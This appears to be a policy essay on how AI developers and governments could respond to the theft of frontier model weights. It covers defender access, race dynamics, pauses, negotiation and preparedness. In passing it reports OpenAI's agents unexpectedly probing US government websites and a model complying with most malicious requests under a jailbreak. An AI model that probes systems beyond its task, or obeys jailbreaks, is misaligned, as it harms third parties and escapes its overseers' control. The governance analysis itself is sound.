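Clauses like these could weaken safeguards across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They warn that companies could lower standards together over time if they measure their risk relative to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's switch to more conditional promises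 as an excuse to weaken their own. But GovAI's reviewers prefer honesty about limits to promises that a company won't keep.

That is a fair defence of making promises conditional on competitors, but not of making them conditional on theft. If a developer could relax its safeguards after its weights were stolen, it would benefit commercially from its own poor security. The frameworks should state that a stolen copy does not count as a competitor's model unless its weights are public, and that even then the developer may relax only the safeguards that publication has made useless.

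### Staged access or general release

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models with strong cyber capabilities in stages. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. On June 9 it released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. So selected defenders had access to a model of this class about two months before the public did.

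OpenAI moved faster with Astra, although its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to selected organisations in its Daybreak Access program, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later.

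In both cases, the public got the model but not all of its hacking ability. After a theft, a general release with similar filters would add little to the patching surge, because the filters would block some of the work defenders need to do. It would also let criminals try any jailbreaks the rival passed on. Restricted access gives each defender more of the model's hacking ability, but it reaches fewer defenders and leaves out many small organisations.

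OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders now have a brief "defender's window" in which AI can give them an advantage before offensive abilities spread. In the example theft, part of that window has already passed, because the rival has had the model for 30 days. If defenders had to wait two months after discovery for access, the rival would already have gained three quarters of the value it will ever get from the stolen model. Software companies and operators of essential systems should therefore get access within days.

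General release can wait until the developer has tested its filters against attacks developed using the stolen weights. The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are a useful precedent for how long preparation might take, but they do not show that defenders were ready. By June, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported. A longer head start helps defenders only if they can install fixes during it.

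Wider access also creates risks, as the contractors' breach of Mythos Preview in April showed. The developer should give defenders access through its own service, with monitoring and individual accounts, and keep the weights on its own machines.

The model's capabilities matter as much as who has it. Defenders can use a model that is good at hacking to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen within weeks. A model that could help make biological weapons therefore needs much tighter limits on access, even after a theft. The table gives a starting point for each case.

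| Who holds the weights | Public? | What the model can do | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and one state | No | Little that public models can't | Carry on, but test customers' agents against new attacks |
| Developer and one state | No | Exceptional hacking, as in the example theft | Give vetted defenders access within days; delay general release; keep the model out of agents that read strangers' text |
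| Developer and one state | No | Serious help with biological weapons | Keep every safeguard; limit unrestricted access to a few vetted researchers |
| Several states or criminal groups | No | Exceptional hacking | Expand defenders' access faster; keep safeguards for everyone else |
| Anyone with enough chips | Yes | Exceptional hacking | Relax filters that mostly hinder defenders; publish a hash of the genuine weights; replace the model in customers' agents |
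| Anyone with enough chips | Yes | Serious help with biological weapons | Keep safeguards on the developer's service; ask hosting companies to remove copies |

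## Speeding up, slowing down or negotiating after the lead shrinks

The theft gives the rival a model as good as the developer's, so the developer's side loses some or all of its lead. A developer with a lead can test a model for safety for months and still release it first. A government with a lead can use its better AI for hacking, weapons or research. It can also bargain with the lead, for example by offering to slow down in return for inspections.

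Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from "at least several months" in May 2026. It says a close race would push companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also says that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends because they restrict its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its argument about competitive pressure wrong.

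In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead in AI covers, how large it must be and how long it must last. Theft makes these questions practical, because a thief who copies the weights can close a gap in models overnight but not a gap in chips.

### How much of the lead comes back

Capability is measured here in months of progress at the pace both sides kept before the theft. On the day of the example theft, the rival's own research stands at 0 and the stolen model at 6. After *t* months, the rival's best model is either the stolen one or the product of its own research, whichever is better. The developer's lead is therefore

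*L* = 6 + *a* × *t* − max(6, *b* × *t*)

where *a* is the developer's pace and *b* the rival's, each compared with the pace before the theft.

The result depends on when each side finishes its next model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The example assumes that both sides finish a model every three months, so the developer finishes its next one two months after discovering the theft.

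The choice also depends on how much the stolen model speeds up research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

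A rival with fewer chips would gain less, because its experiments have to wait for them. If experiments take a share *w* of research time and the model makes everything else *k* times as fast, the pace becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

If *k* is 3, a developer that spends a quarter of its time on experiments would double its pace, which is close to METR's estimate, while a rival that spends half its time on experiments would speed up by only 50%. These shares are invented, but the gap in chips is large. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's in total processing performance, and a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

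| What happens after the theft | Developer's pace | Rival's pace | Lead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen model speeds up neither side | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| It speeds up both, and the developer has more chips | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| It speeds up only the rival | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The rival also stole the training methods; the developer has more chips | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
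| The rival also stole the training methods; both have the same pace | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival stole only the weights and its research is no faster than the developer's, the developer regains its whole lead within six months, because the stolen model doesn't improve while the developer's work continues. If the rival's research is faster, the lead partly recovers and then disappears. Stolen training methods do more lasting damage because they also advance the rival's own research, and the lead then returns only if the developer's research is faster. The damage assessment's finding on methods therefore matters more for this decision than its finding on weights.

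The table is probably somewhat optimistic, since the rival can train the stolen model further. If that added two months of progress, the first row's lead after three months would be one month instead of three. The steady paces in the table are also a simplification. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A lead of a few weeks could then matter more than a six-month lead does today.

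The developer's loss may also be larger than its country's. If another American company has a model at least as good as the stolen one, the United States keeps part of its lead even on the day of the theft.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than taking fewer precautions.

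The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when

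*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader can afford this much safety and no more, because above it the second team would gain by cutting corners to win.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
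| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is lower when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more. The researchers were surprised to find that more information usually increases the danger. A team that knows it is just ahead of a competitor has a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its position.

Theft first narrows the leader's lead. Suppose a six-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.6, and hostility between the two sides, *e*, is 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If the theft halves the gap, safety falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%. The theft will probably also make the two sides more hostile, and if *e* rises to 1, the chance reaches 70%. If the rival sells the weights to another state, the race gains a team. With *µ* and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities known,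 a third team raises the average danger from 67% to 75%.

The paper doesn't cover undiscovered theft, but its payoffs suggest what would happen. The developer still believes the gap is 0.6 and keeps its safety at 0.75. The rival knows the gap is only 0.3, so it can win with safety just below 0.45, and the chance of disaster is about 55%. If the developer finds out, it cuts its safety to 0.375 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%. The model leaves out everything else a warned developer can do, such as patching, so this result is no reason to prefer ignorance. But it does suggest that the developer is most tempted to cut corners in the weeks after discovery.

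The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, and none of the percentages is a forecast. The paper's model assumes one race with one winner, whereas Anthropic argues that the competition has no finish line. The paper also concerns a decisive AI, and a stolen model that is good at hacking is not one.

### Racing to restore the lead

The best argument for speeding up is that a less careful rival may otherwise take the lead. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. If the rival is likely to overtake the developer, hurrying for a few months now could prevent a longer period with the rival in the lead.

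President Trump would probably favour this option. In September 2026 he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", since it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

But the table gives little reason to rush. If only the weights are stolen, the developer regains its lead without rushing unless the rival's research is faster. If the rival also has the training methods and moves at the same pace, a developer that raised its pace from 1.5 to 1.75 by skipping precautions would need two years to regain six months. Adding chips would help more than skipping precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety demands, short of a pause, would cost perhaps 1% or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage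 in compute. The cost may well be higher, since OpenAI's monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing it covers, but even that is small compared with the gap in chips.

Racing to make room for safety also works only if the developer later uses the regained lead for safety, which seems unlikely from a company that has just cut its testing to get ahead. If the developer's defences haven't changed, the rival may also steal the next model and benefit from the developer's spending a second time.

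### Slowing down to secure the next model

A developer could instead hold back its next model until it has closed the way the thief got in. Suppose that the old defences leave a chance *r* of a second theft, the new ones leave a chance *u*, and installing them delays the developer's research by *d* months. In the table's first row, six months after the theft, the developer would be 6 months ahead without the delay and 6 − *d* with it, or level if the rival steals again. Waiting gives the larger expected lead if

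*r* > 1 − (1 − *u*) × (6 − *d*)/6

With *u* at 10%, a one-month delay is worthwhile if the chance of a second theft is above 25%, and a three-month delay if it is above 55%. A developer whose model has just been stolen, perhaps by an intruder who knows its network well, could easily face a 25% risk. Reaching SL5 would take years, but moving the next model to separate machines and cutting the number of people with access might take weeks. The calculation covers only the lead, so it leaves out the safety work staff could do during the delay.

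Waiting would mean accepting parity with the rival for a time, but not necessarily falling behind. When the theft is discovered, the rival still needs three to five months to surpass the stolen model with its own research, or less if it trains the stolen copy further. A pause also gives up more progress when research is faster. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, pausing for a month gives up about two months of ordinary progress.

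OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer can temporarily stop some of its work. After a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, and the company wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it stopped training its latest models again, after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The second pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

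The two pauses together lasted less than a month, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between them. They are good evidence that a developer can stop for a few weeks to fix its security, which is roughly what the one-month delay above requires, but much weaker evidence that it can stop for three months. No other developer had to pause as well. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and neither company was stopping altogether.

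If one company stops for longer, its competitors carry on. Anthropic, as quoted by Lawfare, has written that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A theft weakens this objection in one respect, because the rival has already caught up. The objection still applies to the developer's American competitors, who could take its customers while it rebuilds its defences. The government could reduce this disadvantage by asking all the American developers to make the same security changes at the same time. They probably need those changes anyway if the intruder used common software.

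Many people at the leading companies already want a way to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. As The Decoder points out, they asked only for the ability to slow down, not for a pause.

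*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. In a second essay in November, Amodei responded to the worry about China partly by arguing that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees. A theft would weaken that argument, though America would still have its advantage in chips.

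### Negotiating with the thief

Anthropic thinks talks go best from a large lead, and the side that is ahead does have more to offer and more to threaten with. But the side that is behind has a reason to refuse any freeze, because it would lock in its inferiority. If both sides have the same model, they give up about the same amount by agreeing to a freeze. The rival also gains an interest in keeping the model from others, since criminals or a hostile neighbour could use it against the rival's own networks.

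The history of nuclear arms control partly supports both views. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union planned talks on limiting their missiles, but President Johnson called them off after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. The talks began 15 months later, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, and produced a first agreement in 1972. Being nearly equal may have made a deal possible, but a hostile act delayed the talks by more than a year, about three times the five months left in the example theft.

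Negotiations could build on an agreement that, according to Condon, Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Chinese experts may be suspicious of American calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published its June report, which discussed slowing down, days after reportedly filing for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A proposal to freeze AI development just after the United States had lost its lead would look at least as self-serving.

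In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI argue for an ambitious agreement. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. In their judgement, the risks of losing control of AI and of war are low under a coordinated halt and high if the US government races for dominance. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement. It would also have to cover the use of existing models for research, or the rival could keep using the stolen model to improve its AI.

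Each way of checking such an agreement has a weakness that matters after a theft:

- Limits on pretraining loss: this number measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Pachocki that each company should promise not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measures, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so a rival could improve a stolen model that way without crossing a limit based on loss alone.
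- Limits on large training runs: most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, worries that chips outside any monitoring scheme could soon be enough for dangerous models. A reply points out that the strongest Claude models may have used more.
- Reports on how companies use their chips: Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. They think that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If 6% of the rival's 500,000 chips in the earlier example escaped the auditors, it could hide 30,000, enough for about 470 copies of the stolen model.

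A broad agreement is therefore unlikely to come in time to affect the stolen model, though it could slow the race to build the next one. A narrower agreement looks more realistic, in which both governments promise not to pass on the weights of models with exceptional hacking ability or use such models against hospitals or power grids. The rival could accept this without admitting the theft, and it would have its own reasons to keep at least the first promise. In return, the United States could offer licences for some rented chips, and withdraw them if the weights turned up elsewhere.

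### Whether secure weights encourage racing

One argument against strong weight security is that it makes winning the race more valuable. If anyone can steal the leader's model, the leader won't stay ahead for long, so it matters less who wins. Protecting the weights makes a lead last, which gives both sides more reason to hurry.

In the race model, making the lead last raises the enmity *e*, because another team's success hurts more, but it also protects the gap Δ. In the earlier example, theft halved the gap to 0.3 and left the leader with a safety of 0.375. Security that kept the gap at 0.6 would push the leader's safety below 0.375 only if *e* rose above 1.6, which would mean that each side preferred a disaster to the other's success.

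Weights that are easy to steal also give a developer a reason to use a model quickly, before someone takes it. They make slowing down less attractive, because a developer that pauses to test a model may find that a rival has stolen it and is already using it. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would achieve little if criminals could copy them.

The argument does have some force between states, where a rival that can neither build nor steal a powerful model might see sabotage as its only option. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and working on joint projects. A government that secures its developers' weights could tell the rival in advance which benefits it would share, such as medical discoveries or fixes for software flaws, so that losing the race would harm the rival less.

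## Putting the plan in place before a theft

Many responses to a weight theft reveal information to the rival, and some make other responses harder. A government that decides on each response as it comes up will probably take them in the wrong order. It also has to start preparing before the theft, because some of the preparation takes longer than the five months that remain in the example theft.

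### How the responses conflict

Publicly blaming a rival state for the theft can expose the agent or intercepted message that identified it. Sabotage can end the access an agency was using to watch the rival. Sanctions give the rival's leaders a reason to refuse talks. A private protest or a sudden new rule on chips could warn an intruder who is still inside the developer's network.

Some of these conflicts disappear if the government acts in the right order. If it protests only after the developer has expelled the intruder, the protest can't tip the intruder off. If an agency copies the rival's list of software flaws before any sabotage begins, it loses less if the sabotage ends its access. The developer can start scanning software and reporting flaws before anyone discloses the theft, since AI companies reported so many flaws in 2026 that a few hundred more would hardly stand out.

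The conflict between sanctions and negotiation is harder to avoid. The government can reduce this conflict by first sanctioning only those directly involved in the theft, which leaves it something to offer or threaten in later negotiations.

The cost of waiting also differs from one response to another. On day *t* after discovery, the share of the stolen model's total value still to come is ((150 − *t*)/180)². If a measure removes a share *f* of the remaining value, delaying it from day *t*₁ to day *t*₂ costs

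*D* = *f* × [((150 − *t*₁)/180)² − ((150 − *t*₂)/180)²]

Suppose that sanctions on a few companies would remove 2% of the model's remaining value and a well-prepared cut in chips would remove 30%. Delaying the sanctions from day 7 to day 30 would reduce their effect by 0.4% of the model's total value, while the same delay would reduce the effect of the chip cut by 5.6%. The 2% and 30% figures are invented, but sanctions can usually wait while intelligence agencies finish gathering information, whereas patching and chip limits should start early.

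### A timeline for the example theft

The times in the table count from the day the developer discovers the theft.

| When | Value still to come | Developer | Government | What should wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 69% | Saves evidence, stops log deletion, disconnects its weights and best code, starts scanning software | Takes the developer's report; asks its agencies what they can see in the rival's networks | Anything the intruder might notice |
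| Week 1 | 63% | Expels the intruder; gives vetted defenders access to the model | Privately warns other developers and operators of essential systems; then issues the chip rule | Public blame, sanctions, sabotage |
| Month 1 | 44% | Has been sending out fixes since day 14; announces the theft | Names the rival with a stated degree of confidence; sanctions those directly involved; privately tells the rival what would bring more | The remaining sanctions |
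| Month 6 | None | Trains its next model behind better defences | Watches for transfers of the weights; seeks a narrow agreement not to pass them on | Nothing |

The government issues the chip rule before it publicly blames the rival because foreign data centres need time to end their rentals. It does not have to mention the theft in the rule, though the rival may guess the reason.

Most of the first week's steps are worth taking even if the theft turns out to be a false alarm. The developer has to expel the intruder anyway, and fixing flaws helps everyone who uses the software. These steps can therefore start on reasonable suspicion. The chip rule should wait for stronger evidence because it harms other countries and may provoke retaliation. Public blame should wait for even stronger evidence.

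Some events would change the order. If the rival publishes the weights, there is little reason to keep the theft secret. If the rival is about to attack a hospital network, disrupting that attack comes before protecting an intelligence source.

### What must exist before the theft

Preparation helps most with measures that have several slow steps. Suppose officials need 30 days to draft an emergency rule on rented chips and 30 more to agree on it with the main host countries, and data centres then get 90 days to comply. The ban would take full effect on day 150, when the rival's lead ends. If the draft and the agreements already exist, officials need perhaps three days to issue the rule and could give the largest data centres two weeks to comply. The ban would then take effect on day 17, with 55% of the model's value still to come.

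The plan needs at least the following:

- Fingerprints in every model, and a hash of its weights deposited with a third party.
- Network logs that go back a year. At one megabit per second, copying the full 3 terabytes takes nine months, and the developer in the example needs another month to notice.
- A named official in charge, with a deputy, who can settle disputes between agencies within hours.
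- At least two people at each developer with security clearances, so that an intelligence agency can always reach someone who may hear a classified tip.
- Draft sanctions and export rules, with the legal findings written as far as possible.
- A ranked list of software to scan and patch, with contacts for the people who maintain it.
- Agreements with allies on the wording of a joint statement, the evidence they would need and inspections of data centres.

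A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating major cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. None of them controls export rules, sanctions, or the developer's release decisions, so the official in charge of the response should probably work in the White House. That official could order private warnings and delay another agency's action for a few days, but the president would still decide on sanctions and sabotage.

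Contacts with security clearances take time to arrange because the government has to investigate each person. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies hire facility security officers, who manage clearances at defence contractors. Some companies may already have cleared staff, because eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

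The developer also needs an internal plan specifying who may shut down which systems. A starting point could be the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework with playbooks and a scheme for assigning responsibilities. Any such plan would be useful to a rival because it shows what the developer will do first and what it will miss. The developer should therefore keep the plan on paper or on machines outside its main network.

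Governments face a similar choice about how much to publish. Gekker and colleagues suggest a detailed, largely classified strategy for officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement to deter thieves. They warn that publicly calling AI models strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability. That risk seems small for frontier weights, because every capable intelligence service must already know they are valuable.

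### What the US government has done

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how ready the US government was for three AI emergencies, including a weight theft. In the theft scenario, a developer plans to pause work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. While people are still discussing what to do, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and tries to use the model to build stronger AI.

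The researchers describe how the government might detect and prevent weight theft, but not how it should respond. They reason that because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, the government would have few options after a theft and should put most of its preparation into prevention. They are right that prevention is worth more, but patching alone gives a government a lot to do after a theft.

Their general recommendations suit a theft better. They want written plans for specific scenarios, with flowcharts, contact details and triggers for activating each plan. They cite a Transportation Department emergency guidebook as a model. They also recommend regular drills, a hotline with trained staff, government auditors inside AI companies, a dedicated preparedness office and clearer roles for agencies.

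The government has since followed only part of this advice. An executive order from President Biden had required certain developers to report who possessed their models' weights and how the weights were protected. Wasil and colleagues considered this requirement useful, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| US measure | What it provides | Does it deal with weight theft? |
|---|---|---|
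| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Adds AI to existing plans for responding to incidents | Not in the task it sets for incident response |
| NIST's work on incidents, from May 2026 | New guidance for attacks on AI and for harm caused by AI | Yes, as one example of an attack |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | A voluntary framework for working with frontier developers | It aims to protect American intellectual property generally |
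| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Defence bill for 2027 | Congress could attach the distillation bill | The distillation bill, as introduced, does not cover copied weights |

The Action Plan's passage on incident response mainly concerns AI systems that fail. It assigns NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to a victim. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, lists "model theft" among the attacks that new guidance could cover. NIST planned to begin by updating its existing cybersecurity practices. Those practices end with recovery, which usually means restoring systems and data. After a weight theft, the developer still has its data, and most of the harm happens on other people's networks, so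 the guidance would need a part on warning and helping those people.

The June order has a similar gap between aims and plans. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from adversaries among the order's aims. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a database entry on the order, says it sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and classified tests of AI models. The clearinghouse would be a sensible place for the ranked list of software. A national security memorandum followed on June 6. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the two directives as a sign that the administration, which had given AI companies a relatively free hand, is becoming more cautious.

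*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the September accord. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee the results. These layers are meant to stop the companies' own models from causing harm, including by hacking outsiders, and none covers what a company should do if someone steals a model. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

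*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to set standards for the controls in January. The companies could use this agreement to prepare for theft. The standards could require them to keep a year of logs, inventory every copy of the weights and run an annual drill, all of which an auditor can check.

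Congress has other opportunities to act before a theft. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Under a separate proposal, the Pentagon would write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If those reports covered stolen weights, they would fill a gap in the Pentagon's existing rule, which normally excludes commercial models.

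The US government may have prepared more than it has published. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported criticism that the administration was withholding its framework for evaluating AI models. It is reasonable to keep the details of a response to theft secret, but each developer needs to know whom to call.

Experts outside government still see the gaps that Wasil and colleagues saw. In August 2026, the think tank IFP urged the White House to give agencies, including intelligence agencies, clear roles in countering threats to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities in AI security with help from more than 20 experts, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first in importance. They write that no office is responsible for developing one. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments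 and could profit from several of their other recommendations, but a government strategy would bring it little direct business.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has some of what it would need to respond to a theft. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could help measure what a stolen one can do. Under the National Security Act 2023, stealing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison.

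The EU's code of practice covers reports of stolen weights, but a joint European response could be slow. The EU can impose sanctions over a cyberattack only if all member states agree. It imposed its first such sanctions in July 2020, partly over the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks three years earlier.

China has also planned for AI emergencies. A 2024 framework from its national cybersecurity standards committee lists the theft of model parameters as a risk, and the government added AI security to its national emergency plan in 2025. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. If officials classed a weight theft as serious, a Chinese developer would probably have to tell its government much sooner than an American one would.

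### What exercises have tested

RAND has used "Day After" games since the 1990s to help officials think about possible crises. In 1995, it ran one on cyberattacks for national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. In a scenario set in 2000, groups of players advised the president during a Persian Gulf crisis while attackers disrupted networks in the United States and allied countries. After the crisis worsened, the players returned to the present and discussed what the government should prepare.

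The game showed how hard it was to identify the attacker and keep a coalition together. Players widely agreed that the government needed a single leader, based in the Executive Office of the President, to handle such attacks. Three decades later, no office is responsible for deterring AI theft, which suggests that agreement in a game does not easily become policy.

In a more recent RAND game on advanced AI, players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a major cyberattack involving AI. Their choices depended heavily on who or what they thought was behind it. In the example theft, officials would also have difficulty identifying the culprit in the first weeks, which is another reason to start with measures that don't require knowing who it was.

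The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. In its exercises, players take roles such as the American president, the head of a leading AI company, China's leaders and the AI itself.

CISA held a government exercise in June 2024 in which more than 50 experts from agencies and companies practised sharing information about an attack on an AI system. The exercise led to a voluntary playbook in January 2025, which defines an incident to include a loss of confidentiality. That would include the theft of model weights.

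War games are weak evidence of what a rival would do. The designers choose how fast AI improves, and a referee often decides whether sabotage works, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. Americans playing Chinese leaders may act as Americans expect Chinese leaders to act. Players also have no investors or careers to protect, so disclosing a theft is easier for them than for a real company.

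Exercises are a good way to find faults in a plan, such as an expired clearance or two agencies that each think the other is in charge. If each of the seven preparations has an independent 90% chance of working after a theft, the chance that all of them work is only 48%.

Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises specifically on model theft. A useful one could start on the day of discovery in the example theft, with logs that show a large transfer but not its contents. The developer's staff and officials would use their real contacts and draft rules. A second team would play the rival, seeing only what the rival could see, such as new patches, a chip rule or a protest, and would record when it realised that the developer knew about the theft. If that team usually guessed from the patches in the first week, the government would have little reason to delay public warnings to keep the discovery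 secret.
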